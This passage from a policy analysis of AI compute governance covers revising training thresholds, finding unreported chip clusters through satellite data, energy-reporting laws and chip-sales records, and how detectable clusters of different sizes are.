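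The bureau also says it will watch for other countries that tolerate evasion, and may restrict imports from them, tighten their access to chips, or add companies and individuals to its blacklist. The Secretary of Commerce can add to the five countries that need licenses because of the risk of diversion.

### Changing the threshold later

Since nobody knows how fast training methods will improve, a law should let officials revise the threshold without a new statute. The EU AI Act gives the European Commission this power over its 10^25 threshold. Biden's order also set temporary figures and required Commerce to replace them.

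Consulting everyone first can make revision too slow. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body change a training limit or cluster size immediately when waiting would create a security risk. The change would expire after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. A national regulator could have a similar emergency power and take the usual public comments afterward.

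Officials may sometimes need to raise a threshold. As chips get cheaper, more hospitals, banks and universities will own clusters of a size that only frontier developers once had. Registering them all would take inspectors' time without revealing much about frontier training. A regular review, perhaps once a year, could consider both how little compute a dangerous model needs and how many owners would have to report.

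### What Epoch AI can see from outside

If an owner didn't report a cluster, officials would need another way to find it. Epoch AI already tracks large AI data centers using satellite images, permits and company statements. The images show when buildings, electrical substations and cooling equipment appear, and the amount of cooling equipment suggests roughly how much power the site can use. Permits and company statements help identify the owner and its plans.

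AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*, which republishes Epoch's data, showed 96 sites in the version of November 18, 2026. Of these, 76 were at least partly running, and the other 20 were under construction. The largest was Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts, followed by SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 946 and Oracle's Stargate campus in Texas at 824. Epoch's list includes sites that customer-identification rules miss because companies use them for their own work, such as Meta's Prometheus in Ohio. But it covers only the largest AI data centers.

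Epoch AI estimates most large owners' total chip holdings from Nvidia's sales and other financial figures, but it estimates xAI's from the capacity of its data centers. That makes sense for xAI because most of its chips are in two enormous sites. It would work less well for Google, which has many data centers and uses them for much besides AI.

The power figures can be far off. AIAIAI.FYI lists the Texas campus at 824 megawatts now and 1,154 planned by November 1, 2026, a date that had already passed when the list came out. Two large sites in Malaysia show the same pattern, and at all three the planned figure is almost exactly 1.4 times the current one. The constant ratio suggests that the two figures measure different things, such as typical use and maximum capacity, though construction may instead have fallen behind. The difference in Texas is 330 megawatts, enough for about 236,000 H100s.

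Even an accurate power figure leaves the number of chips uncertain. Prometheus's 471 megawatts could supply about 336,000 H100s at 1,400 watts each, or the equivalent of about 431,000 at the rate implied by OpenAI's figures. Knowing which chips Meta had installed could narrow this range, but the chips aren't visible from above.

Company statements can also be hard to check. In January 2024, Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100, during the year. Omdia, a market research firm, later estimated that Meta had bought 224,000. Meta didn't confirm whether it had met its goal, so outsiders can't tell whether it fell short or Omdia's estimate was too low.

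### Energy and environmental reports

A government could get better power figures by requiring them. Under Beyer and Barragán's bill, the operator of any site above 50 megawatts that houses equipment for training or running AI would have to report the site's environmental effects to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year. The threshold would apply to a "connected group" of facilities too, so a company couldn't avoid reporting by dividing a campus into smaller buildings. The EPA would publish the reports except for confidential business information.

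The duty applies to operators whether or not they rent out their machines, so it would cover Google's and Meta's own data centers as well as Amazon's. All the sites named above are many times larger than the threshold. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, bring together industry, local governments and others to develop standards for measuring AI's environmental impact. Such standards could make companies' power figures easier to compare.

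The bill's enforcement is weak. The EPA would first ask an operator that missed the deadline to fix the problem, and it could impose a penalty only if no report arrived within six months. The bill sets no amount for the penalty and gives the EPA no extra money. An earlier version, from 2024, would have created only a voluntary reporting system.

Annual reports would also come too late to help officials supervise a training run. A 50-megawatt site running at full power uses 438 gigawatt-hours in a year. A run of 10^26 operations on H100s uses about 98 gigawatt-hours, so the site could have completed four such runs, or none, by the time the EPA saw the total. Officials could still use the total to calculate the most training the company could have done, and possibly to detect that it had registered too few chips.

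Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which improves the prospects for mandatory reporting, but the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress. Senator Ed Markey introduced a Senate version with four other Democrats. Concern about electricity prices is much more widely shared. In September 2026, the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill asking state regulators to consider making data centers above 100 megawatts pay for the grid upgrades they need, but Senate Democrats blocked it. The bill would have given utilities and their regulators another reason to identify sites able to hold about 71,000 H100s, though it wouldn't have produced reports on AI training.

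The European Union already has a data-center database under its 2023 energy-efficiency law. Data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report each year, whether or not they do AI work. That is a hundredth of the American bill's threshold and roughly enough to power 400 H100s with their servers. The reports identify the owner, operator and location, and include energy and water use. Officials have the individual reports, but the public sees only national and EU-wide totals, so outside researchers can't look up one company's site.

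A European AI regulator could therefore start with a fairly complete list of addresses and compare it with what developers say about their training. The regulator would still have to find out which data centers held AI chips. The database exists to track efficiency and doesn't record what a company's computers are working on.

### Which sizes are hard to hide?

Scher and colleagues assess how well governments could find clusters of different sizes. The table combines their judgments with the power and training times calculated as before.

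| H100s in the cluster | Power | Time to 10^26 operations | Could outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 29 days | Yes, from its size, power lines and heat; the press reports on many |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 10 months | Probably, if intelligence services looked for it |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 8 years | Unclear; satellite images help less, so sales records and interviews matter more |
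| 100 | 140 kilowatts | 80 years | With difficulty |
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 500 years | With great difficulty |

The largest sites need heavy transmission lines that are visible even in public satellite images. A company could bury the lines, but the digging would be slow and visible too. It could also put its chips in a building that already used a lot of electricity, such as an aluminum smelter. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit smelters to make sure nobody has converted one.

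A 14-megawatt cluster stands out less clearly. In 2023, Egan and Heim cited an estimate that hundreds of data centers had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and most of them didn't hold AI chips. A satellite can show that such a building exists, but officials would probably need other evidence to tell whether it is used for AI.

Chip sales are the best place to look for this evidence, because very few companies make advanced AI chips. But the records can be hard to follow, because Nvidia often sells through server manufacturers and distributors, and its accounts may not name the final owner. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, which shows how many chips can go missing from official records. An American company that can buy chips legally has much less reason to hide a purchase, but the same resale channels exist in the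 United States.

Investigators might also learn of a large cluster from the electricians, cooling technicians, equipment suppliers and AI researchers it requires. Scher and colleagues rate interviews as very useful to a country's own authorities for finding clusters of 100 H100s or more. They consider whistleblowers less dependable for this purpose, but especially valuable when one country is checking another.

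Officials would begin with the largest sites, monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents from the first day of the agreement. Clusters above 1,000 would follow by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but finding everything above 16 could take two years. Most AI chips are in a small number of very large facilities, so officials would account for the majority of chips early.

A national register could start with a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would include nearly any cluster that could reach 10^26 operations within a year. Officials would have a fair chance of catching an owner that failed to register a cluster of that size. They could lower the threshold later if training methods improved or they got better at finding small sites. At a threshold of 100, dishonest owners could ignore the rule with little risk, so the paperwork would fall mainly on honest ones.

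### An unreported cluster in a well-known building

A regulator can know exactly where a data center is without knowing what it is used for. Google's site in Pryor, Oklahoma, uses an estimated 368 megawatts, but the AIAIAI.FYI list labels its use by Google DeepMind "speculative". The list calls OpenAI and Microsoft "likely" users of two Microsoft campuses. Anthropic, SpaceX's AI lab and the coding-tool company Cursor share Colossus 2, and the site's total power doesn't show how much each uses. The list names no owner or user for the two Malaysian sites.

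For in-house training, this uncertainty matters more than secret buildings do. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need 14 megawatts, less than 4% of the power at Pryor. If Google left such a cluster out of its report, the gap would be too small to notice in a satellite-based estimate. Even exact electricity bills might not reveal it, because Google could say that the power went to search, video or cloud customers.

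Officials could compare the report with deliveries from chip makers. If Nvidia's records showed 50,000 chips going to a site where the owner had registered 40,000, officials could ask the owner about the other 10,000. This is harder with Google's TPUs, because Google designs them and keeps most of them, so there may be no sale to an outside customer. But Google produces them with Broadcom, and Epoch AI used Broadcom's disclosures to estimate that Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs in 2025. A regulator with the right to see Broadcom's records could count the chips Google received, and inspectors could then check where Google had installed them.
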